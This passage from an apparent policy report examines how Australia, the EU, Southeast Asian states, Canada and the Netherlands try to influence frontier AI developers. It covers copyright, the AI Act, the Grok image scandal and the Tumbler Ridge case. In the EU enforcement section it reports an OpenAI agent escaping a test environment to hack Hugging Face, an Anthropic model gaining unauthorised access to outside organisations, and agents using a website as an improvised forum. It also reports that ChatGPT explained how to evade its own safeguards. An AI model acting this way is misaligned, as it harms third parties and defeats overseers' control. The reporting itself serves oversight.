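The coalition objects to all three. It argues that they would breach Australia's treaty obligations, pay creators a tiny fraction of what their work is worth and destroy the market for voluntary licences. The last objection is persuasive where companies would otherwise have negotiated, because few would pay more than a fee set by law. But that market hardly exists in Australia. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, says no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material there in four years. It blames the companies, but their failure to ask also suggests that waiting for voluntary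 deals will not bring Australian songwriters much money.

The treaty problem also affects developers. Australia has to protect foreign works, and a training run in Sydney would copy American, British and Japanese books along with Australian ones. A scheme covering only Australian works would leave most of that copying legally risky, but extending it to foreign works would bring objections from their rights holders.

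### No decision since September

Parliament has moved towards changing the law, but the government hasn't chosen a scheme. In October the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence urged Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to examine and change copyright settings so that creators were paid and kept control. David Pocock, an independent senator, said Albanese's office had marked up the committee's letter before it was sent. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that AAP, an Australian news agency, saw the comments. The committee's two chairs insisted that it was still working independently.

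The committee's final report, published on 24 November, recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to receive payment from companies training large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. But *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) points out that the report does not explain how payment would work. The report also recommends both strengthening copyright and keeping Australia attractive to AI investors. *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that the main opposition parties support a change, but the music industry still opposes it.

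Draft legislation is due early in 2027, and the courts may become involved before then. On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal notes that the case would challenge training without consent, whereas a payment scheme assumes that training can continue if companies pay. A successful case would make a legal route to training in Australia more valuable to developers, but the lawyers would probably have to address the fact that much of the copying took place abroad.

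### Who would control a training site

If Anthropic trained its next model in New South Wales, Anthropic or an American cloud company would own the chips, and American export controls would still apply to them. Anthropic would control access to the weights and could copy them to the United States when training finished. Its engineers could run much of the work from California. Australia would control the land, the power connection and the law that applied to anyone on the site.

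Training a model in Australia would not automatically give Australians access to it. Washington could bar foreigners from using the finished model, as it did in June, while the data centre continued training the next one. The company could cut off Australian customers without leaving the country, even though, as Merchant argues, its expensive hardware there would make leaving difficult. Hosting would protect access only if Australia linked the two in an agreement.

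Influence over safety is more plausible, because the regulator could reach local staff and records. Legislation could also make early testing by ASD a condition of using the site, and any faults it found could lead to changes for users everywhere (level 3). A new site would not slow development (level 4) and would probably speed it up.

But Australia's officials and Merchant want local training for partly incompatible reasons. The officials want to bring developers under Australian jurisdiction, while Merchant's argument that Washington would allow local training depends on Australia not using that jurisdiction against American interests. If ASD wanted to test a half-trained model and the White House objected, as it did to early British testing in September, the developer would probably side with Washington.

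### Threats, trust and the order of concessions

Merchant is right to rule out threats such as cutting the power to an American training site, because a close ally can't easily threaten the US government. If Australia carried out that threat, it might win the dispute, but no developer would build there again and Washington would reconsider how much it shared with Australia in other areas.

Trust has brought Australia benefits such as AUKUS technology and probably its place in the expanded Mythos programme, but it is less effective at preventing a cut-off. The June ban covered Australia even though it was already a trusted ally. Merchant could fairly reply that Australia had no AI agreement at the time, and that a written exemption would give American officials who favoured Australia something to cite. This is a good reason to seek an exemption, but it also shows that Australia needs more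 than trust.

Australia has more leverage with AI developers than with Washington, because the developers want a copyright change that it hasn't yet granted. It can withhold the change without threatening anyone, since the present law stays in place until parliament acts. Developers can train elsewhere, which limits the conditions they will accept, but Anthropic's public request suggests that they value permission. Approvals for new data centres and later expansions give Australia similar leverage, and a company that needs to expand a site every year or two would have to keep applying for them.

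The order of these concessions therefore matters, because if parliament first passed a general permission to train, every developer would receive it, including any that had promised Australia nothing. The government could instead limit permission to companies that accept early testing, pay creators and guarantee computing capacity for sensitive Australian work. The committee has moved in this direction. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that it recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use and placing conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. A developer could agree to most of these conditions on its own, but it could not promise that the US government would not restrict Australia's access.

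## The EU AI Act: rules backed by a large market

The European Union already imposes most of the duties that Australia plans to legislate for in 2027. Its AI Act requires the makers of powerful models to assess the models' risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The EU is a market of about 450 million people, roughly sixteen times Australia's population. If the EU can't change how frontier developers behave through law, a smaller state acting alone is unlikely to.

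So far the Act has given officials in Brussels more information about frontier models, but cases where a developer changed a model because of the Act are much harder to find.

### How the Act reaches American companies

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Act therefore covers OpenAI when a bakery in Lyon pays for ChatGPT, even if all the engineers and chips involved are in the United States.

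A developer's duties depend on how much computing it used in training. CSET (2025) puts the lower threshold at 10^23 operations. Above that, a developer has to document its model, summarise its training data and comply with EU copyright law. Above 10^25 operations, the law treats a model as posing "systemic risk", and the developer has four more duties:

- to evaluate the model
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
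- to track and report serious incidents
- to protect the model against hackers and physical theft

The higher threshold is a tenth of the Californian one used earlier to identify frontier developers, so it also covers models no longer at the frontier, such as GPT-4.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. The office can first demand documents. If those are inadequate, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of taking further action.

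The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion, hundreds of times the largest fine under Australia's social media ban.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

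### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed a large part of the Act. The delays apply to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not to those for general-purpose models. The table combines dates from Soares, Christoph and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

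| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Notices and labels for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, with four more months for existing systems to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
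| Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Companies therefore had a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them.

### What the safety chapter requires

The Act does not explain in detail how a company should "assess and mitigate" a systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to supply this detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) matters most for frontier developers.

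A company that follows it starts by writing a safety framework, which sets out how the company will judge and manage risks. For each model, it must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add protections and assess the model again before going ahead.

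This last rule covers development as well as release, so in principle it could stop a training run, which would be influence at level 4 (what companies build and how fast). But each company chooses its own limits, and it can update its framework as long as it records the change and the reason. Setting limits in advance therefore provides only part of the protection CSET says it does against a company loosening them just before a launch.

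The company also has to give the AI Office a report on each model. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, gives its evaluation results with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least twice a year. After release, it has to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily gave British testers similar access in 2025.

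The chapter sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a French health portal in June instead of the Australian one, and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, because it had documented the incident by 12 August. It emailed the Australians more than three weeks after that deadline.

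Two details limit how useful this is to Brussels. The report on a model is due only by the time the model goes on sale, and a company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore has no guaranteed time to examine a model before launch. A company may also remove information from the report if its own country's national security laws require it. After June, it is easy to imagine Washington insisting on this for test results about hacking or biological weapons, the results European officials would most want to see.

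The public sees much less. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Who signed and what it commits them to

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

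Meta refused to sign the voluntary Code, but the Act still binds it. A company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information and access. For companies that do sign, the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a signatory can withdraw at any time. Signing is therefore a fairly small commitment, and in return the company gets a more predictable regulator.

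### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some of the most advanced developers about security, the access to models they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

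The Commission soon turned its attention to AI agents that had attacked other organisations. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models.

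In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. UK AISI has no power to issue such requests.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The Commission's best reply is that the duties apply to the developer of a model with systemic risk, and that the Code's signatories agreed to manage such risks during development too. But the Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Act's legal reach. The exemption would be a weaker defence if the agent ran on a model the company was already selling. Australia will face the same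 problem with its own bill.

The Commission has not announced a fine or a recall under these rules, which is not surprising after four months. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but issued no fines in the first year.

### What companies have changed

Companies were already doing some of what the Act requires, so a document that matches the Act is weak evidence of its influence. For example, the safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, lists as then in force at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta dated from between April and July 2025, before the Act's duties applied. Google DeepMind published its framework in September, but that was already version 3.0. xAI's framework is the most plausible case of European influence because it appeared on 20 August 2025,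 less than three weeks after the duties began, though the timing alone doesn't show why xAI published it.

Since then, California's SB 53 has also required large frontier developers to publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents. The evaluation group METR has written an example framework that draws mainly on the European Code and secondarily on SB 53 (METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025)). A company can evidently satisfy both with much the same document, so it is hard to tell which law prompted recent updates.

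Training-data summaries are easier to trace to the Act, but compliance has been poor. Euractiv reports that many companies provided only brief information or none, which is why the Commission followed up in August.

The Act's clearest effect is on incident reporting. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, and Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this. Without the Act, an American company would have had little reason to report an attack on another American company to a European regulator. The regulator may have learned little from the report, though. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

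OpenAI did not file reports on two other incidents. In one, independent researchers found that its agents had in May targeted RubyGems, an online store of software components. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. In the other, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act's vague wording allows.

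In mid-September, OpenAI announced a new internal system for faster reporting. Earlier that month, the Commission had warned developers about reporting. The warning was probably only one of several causes, because current and former employees of AI companies were also raising safety concerns in public.

This evidence is all weaker than the evidence from Britain, where a small government team with no legal powers found specific faults that OpenAI described and repaired. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because most of what the AI Office receives is confidential and the office has had its full powers for only four months. Still, the British team has a better public record of changing products than the AI Act does.

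### Delayed European releases

Companies have often launched AI products late in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, reached the EU in February 2025, nearly three months after the United States.

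All of these decisions came before August 2025, so the duties on general-purpose models weren't yet in force. Google's delay and Meta's decision had more to do with privacy law. Europe had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos Preview because of the partner vetting described earlier, not the Act. It is hard to find a clear case of a developer holding back a model because of the AI Act. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to comment on which model versions are available in the EU, so outsiders can't easily check.

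The earlier delays show that developers can release in Europe a few months late without losing much. A developer that found the Act too demanding would probably delay its European releases long before it gave up the market.

### When one market's rules spread

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies apply EU rules everywhere because separate versions would cost more. A carmaker might fit every car with a part that only Europe requires, to avoid running two production lines.

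EU rules on frontier models seem likely to affect users outside Europe too. CSET points out that training a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold is so expensive that companies are unlikely to build separate ones for different jurisdictions. If European rules led a developer to remove dangerous biology papers from its training data, users in Melbourne would get the same safer model.

But a developer can often comply by adding a filter for European accounts or writing an extra report. It then saves no money by following the EU's rules worldwide, and that saving is what drives the Brussels effect. The effect should be strongest for rules about training, testing and the security of model weights, and weakest for rules about the content of a chatbot's answers.

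Smaller states could still use the reports that developers write for the AI Office. Giving Australia a copy, for example, would take a developer almost no extra work. The AI Office has to keep the reports confidential, so Australia would need to require developers by law to provide them directly. Few developers would delay an Australian launch to avoid sharing a report they had already written.

### American pressure and Leicht's objection

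Anton Leicht thinks this kind of regulation is losing its force. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he accepts that rules for entering a vital market can in practice regulate how companies develop their models, and he calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool. But he considers serious enforcement politically unrealistic, because a developer can ask the US government for help if a rule becomes a real nuisance. He also argues that the Brussels effect works best when officials settle the details before politicians notice, as they largely did with the EU's privacy law, but that AI now gets too much attention for this to happen.

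There is good evidence for the American pressure. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Since the June suspension, the US government has also been able to credibly threaten Europe's access to frontier models. An EU official considering a recall has to weigh the risk of US retaliation as well as the harm to European businesses that use the model.

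The Commission nevertheless sent its first requests for information to developers about a month after Trump's warning, and followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. These requests don't refute Leicht's actual claim, because answering them mainly takes lawyers' time, but they do count against the strongest version of his argument, that the Commission is too frightened to act. An order to keep a new model off the European market until the developer improved its security would test his claim much better.

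Leicht also doubts that the Act adds enough to SB 53 to justify the effort. He is probably right if the comparison is between published documents, but the enforcement powers are very different. SB 53 caps penalties at US$1 million per violation and doesn't allow California to inspect or recall a model. Congress could also override SB 53, but not the EU Act. The EU therefore has more legal power over frontier developers than any other middle power, but the Commission has yet to use it for anything that a developer would try hard to avoid.

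## Grok in Southeast Asia and OpenAI in Canada: pressure after an incident

Governments can sometimes change an AI product without a law as elaborate as the AI Act. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of women and children. Within days xAI restricted what Grok could do, and some of the restrictions applied worldwide. British Columbia has had much less success with OpenAI, which it accuses of failing to warn police about a user who later killed eight people. Both disputes concern products already in use, so they mainly test influence at level 2 (how models are sold and behave in a country).

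### Two weeks in January

Grok answers users publicly on Musk's social network, X, and has its own website and app. In summer 2025 xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). By late December, many X users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire", according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). Most of these people were women, and about 2% appeared to be minors.

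Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). On 8 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. Two days later Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, according to a Reuters report published by VnExpress, *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Malaysia followed on 11 January. Its regulator had already asked X and xAI for safeguards, but the companies had pointed to tools for reporting images after they were made.

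Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California announced its own on 14 January, and X published its main changes late that day. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

| Change | Where it applied | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Image tools only for paying subscribers | Worldwide | Free users |
| No editing of photos to put real people in revealing clothing | Worldwide | Everyone using the Grok account on X |
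| No generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear | Only where such images are illegal | Everyone using Grok on X |

In practice, the changes covered less than this. TechSpot found that the subscriber limit stopped free users only when they made a request in a public reply to Grok. They could still use the editing tool on X's desktop site and in the app. When the Associated Press tested Grok the morning after the 14 January announcement, free users could still edit images through a button on X and on Grok's own website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

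### Which pressure moved xAI

The national blocks can't have been the only cause of xAI's restrictions, because xAI made the first one before Indonesia acted. Ofcom's deadline was then a day away, and complaints had also come from France, India and the EU. The broader restrictions came four days after Indonesia's block, but also after Britain had opened its investigation and on the day California announced its own. It's impossible to say which of these mattered most.

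X blocked people from generating bikini images only in places where local law prohibited them, which suggests it was responding to legal risk country by country. TechSpot reports that Britain was one of them. But X restricted photo editing worldwide, even though Ofcom had said that British law did not require X to change what people in other countries could see. Bad publicity and pressure from many governments at once probably explain the worldwide restriction better than any single country's law. A single rule may also have been simpler to run.

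California's involvement probably helped the foreign governments. *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (Nolan, 2026) warned that Ofcom's case could start a free speech dispute with the United States. It is harder for the United States to object on those grounds when the attorney general of its most populous state is investigating the same images.

There is less evidence that investors or lawsuits caused the January changes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI that month over similar images. In May, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Such claims give the company a financial reason to maintain its safeguards, but the May disclosure came too late to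 explain why xAI introduced them.

### Fast blocks and a slow investigation

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could act quickly because they had often blocked websites for pornography, gambling and illegal sales. Sagun Trajano (2026) argues in *Grok* that this experience explains their speed better than religious conservatism, since other conservative countries did not act against Grok. The threat of a block was also credible because a block would do these countries little harm. People in Jakarta who lost Grok could switch to another chatbot the same day.

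The governments accepted fairly weak evidence when they lifted the blocks. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* reports that Malaysia's regulator had appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings but restored access on 23 January after a meeting with X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that X itself had "confirmed" the safeguards were in place. Indonesia announced Grok's conditional return on 1 February, after X sent a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for responding to incidents. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that officials promised to keep checking and to block Grok again if they found violations.

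Ofcom has greater powers than it has used. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and in the worst cases ask a court to have a service blocked. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom audited Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Nine months after opening the case, it had not decided whether X had broken the law (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). On 6 October Oliver Griffiths, its head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee that the court process did not allow "particularly speedy action" and suggested giving Ofcom an interim power for urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

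During the investigation, Ofcom found one fault that X fixed as soon as the regulator raised it: some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. This fault was unrelated to the Grok images that started the case.

British law also had a gap. Ofcom explained in February that it could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers images that people share with each other. From 6 February, a man who used the app to undress a colleague in a photograph and kept the result to himself would have been committing a crime, but Ofcom still could not have pursued xAI for making the image.

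### How well the restrictions held

Grok's restrictions have only partly worked. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok, some realistic, including images of celebrities and a member of the US Congress. According to InternetUA's account of the investigation, users avoided the filters by describing scenes indirectly. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Indonesia had said it would consider another block if it found violations like these.

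In preliminary findings released that summer, Canada's privacy commissioner also reported seeing no evidence yet that the new limits worked. The commissioner said xAI might have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper safeguards from the start. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that those people had not consented.

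PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, drawing on a September investigation by the New York Times, reports that X had reined in Grok but still struggled with abuse material that users posted. By blocking access, the governments got xAI to announce new safeguards and make a real change to the product, but they were much less effective at ensuring that the safeguards worked, and determined users could get around them.

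### How the affair reached EU law

The European Union responded to the outrage over Grok with a permanent rule. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus before the affair began. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament proposed adding to it a ban on "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Negotiators agreed to the ban on 7 May, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links their decision directly to Grok.

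The ban has applied since 2 December, less than 11 months after Indonesia's block. That is fast for EU legislation, and it was possible largely because lawmakers were already amending the Act. A separate bill would probably have taken much longer.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* summary, a company can't sell a system in the EU that can make such material unless the system has adequate technical safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 7% is more than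 twice the percentage for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

Because the ban applies to the AI system, it can cover a standalone app that British law misses. But it may be narrower than X's own promise in the images it covers. Many of the images that caused the scandal showed women in bikinis or underwear, and a bikini picture might not show "intimate parts". If courts read the words literally, xAI could comply with the ban while still allowing much of what people complained about in January.

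The ban will also be hard to enforce against small operators. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 3 December 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge the law, but an anonymous website has much less to lose than xAI, which has paying European subscribers and a famous owner.

### Tumbler Ridge and the call that OpenAI didn't make

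On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Investigators found that the attacker had made threats on ChatGPT, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

The province alleges that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations before the shooting but did not tell the police. On 21 September it sued the company in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It is hard to know whether a call would have been enough, because that depends on how specific the threats were and what the police could lawfully have done about them. But alleging that OpenAI had noticed the conversations is more serious than claiming that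 it should have been looking for them.

Sam Altman apologised publicly and OpenAI promised safety reforms, but the lawsuit alleges that the company never delivered them, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). This is one side's case, and OpenAI may be able to show that it now alerts police more readily. If the allegation is true, Canada can't yet claim to have won a new rule on alerting police, either at home or for users elsewhere.

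Canadian officials have also had trouble getting information. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Days later, an American journalist published some of those conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. The federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

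Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The province has to ask because criminal law is a federal responsibility in Canada. B.C.'s independent privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation. The Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the order. OpenAI is entitled to challenge the order, but doing so will probably delay any answer about what its staff knew.

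Publicity after the shooting most likely prompted Altman's apologies, since they came before the province sued. Suing in California makes sense for a government that wants more than an apology, because a Californian court can order a Californian company to hand over documents and pay damages. This avoids the difficulty of collecting a foreign fine. But British Columbia loses some control, because an American court will decide the case, which could take years.

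### Why police alerts are harder to settle than images

Indonesia could test whether Grok had changed by typing in a request, but outsiders cannot easily tell when OpenAI decides to call the police, because that decision depends on private conversations and internal reviews. Australia faced a similar problem when OpenAI was late to report the Medicare portal breach, since only the company knew what had happened.

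The right rule is also less obvious. Suppose OpenAI reviews 10 million users who have written about violence, ten of whom are planning an attack (these numbers are invented). If its system wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, the police will receive about 10,000 false reports. Officers could miss the ten dangerous users among them, and they would visit many novelists and worried teenagers. A stricter threshold would avoid most of these false alarms but might miss the next attacker. Canada could reasonably ask OpenAI to publish its threshold and the number of alerts it sends, so that outsiders can judge how it balances false alarms against missed attackers.

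OpenAI could easily limit a new rule to Canada. It has to work out which police force to contact and what local privacy law allows, so it could lower the threshold for contacting police about Canadian accounts and leave it unchanged elsewhere. A change in how its systems detect threats would be more likely to spread to other countries, because OpenAI would have little reason to run a less accurate detector in Australia.

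### The limit at training

xAI could make all its announced changes with payment checks, location checks and filters, while leaving the underlying image model as it was. The EU's ban allows the same approach. A company could instead remove explicit images from its training data, which would change the model for everyone (level 3), but the law doesn't require this if other safeguards are adequate.

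Some of the legal cases also concern how xAI built Grok. The British privacy regulator is investigating Grok's development as well as its use, including whether xAI processed personal data lawfully. In November the American states of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over Grok's design, alleging that the companies had avoided safeguards (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). A ruling against xAI in any of these cases could force it to change how it builds its models, though American states brought two of the three.

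The main demands in the Canadian dispute concern people and procedures at OpenAI, such as who reads a flagged conversation and when they call the police. The report that ChatGPT explained how to evade its own safeguards is different, because OpenAI might need to train the model further to correct that behaviour. But British Columbia's central complaint would still apply if the model had behaved perfectly but a human reviewer had failed to call the police. Neither dispute involved a demand to limit or delay the next model, so neither was an attempt at level 4.

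## The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates: supplying what developers need

The governments that pressed xAI and OpenAI after an incident could get a product's filters changed, but not the way either company trains its models. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) supply things that developers need before training can start. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the UAE can offer money, land and electricity. If controlling an input gives a middle power influence over how developers build models (level 3) or how fast (level 4), the Dutch should have more of that influence than almost any other country.

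There is no public record of either government asking a developer to change a model. The Dutch have spent seven years arguing with Washington over what ASML can sell to China. The Emiratis gave up their AI ties with China and promised a great deal of money in return for American chips.

### From ASML's machines to a trained model

A chip contains billions of tiny switches called transistors, and smaller transistors can do more computing with the same electricity. Lithography machines print the transistors' pattern by projecting light onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Most use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Its wavelength is too long for the finest patterns, so chipmakers have to print the same layer several times, which takes longer, costs more and causes more defects, according to ORF America's *Beyond ASML*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres and can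 print features smaller than 7 nanometres in one exposure.

This light is very hard to produce and control. ASML's machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb it, so the light must travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. ASML spent about two decades developing the technology, partly with money from Intel, TSMC and Samsung, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up. A new competitor would have to recreate both the machine and ASML's network of suppliers, then persuade a chipmaker to trust the machine in a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars. Even ASML sold only 48 EUV systems in 2025, along with 279 DUV systems, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

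Several other companies stand between one of these machines and a trained model:

1. Nvidia or another designer draws up the chip.
2. A chipmaker, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints it layer by layer and uses EUV for the finest layers. Chip production can take more than a thousand steps, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).
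3. TSMC or a packaging company joins the chip to stacks of fast memory.
4. Manufacturers build the chips into servers, and a cloud company installs them in a data centre.
5. The developer trains its model on them.

Because ASML does not sell to OpenAI or Anthropic, the Dutch government could hurt either company only by withholding machines from chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. That would also hurt everyone who buys phones or cars containing their chips.

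### Seven years of export decisions

Washington started pressing the Dutch well before it imposed its own broad controls on chip sales to China in October 2022. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch let the licence lapse. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) attributes the EUV ban to American rules, but the decision was formally Dutch. American politicians still take credit for it. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) reports that its chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the first Trump administration for "successfully pressing" the Dutch.

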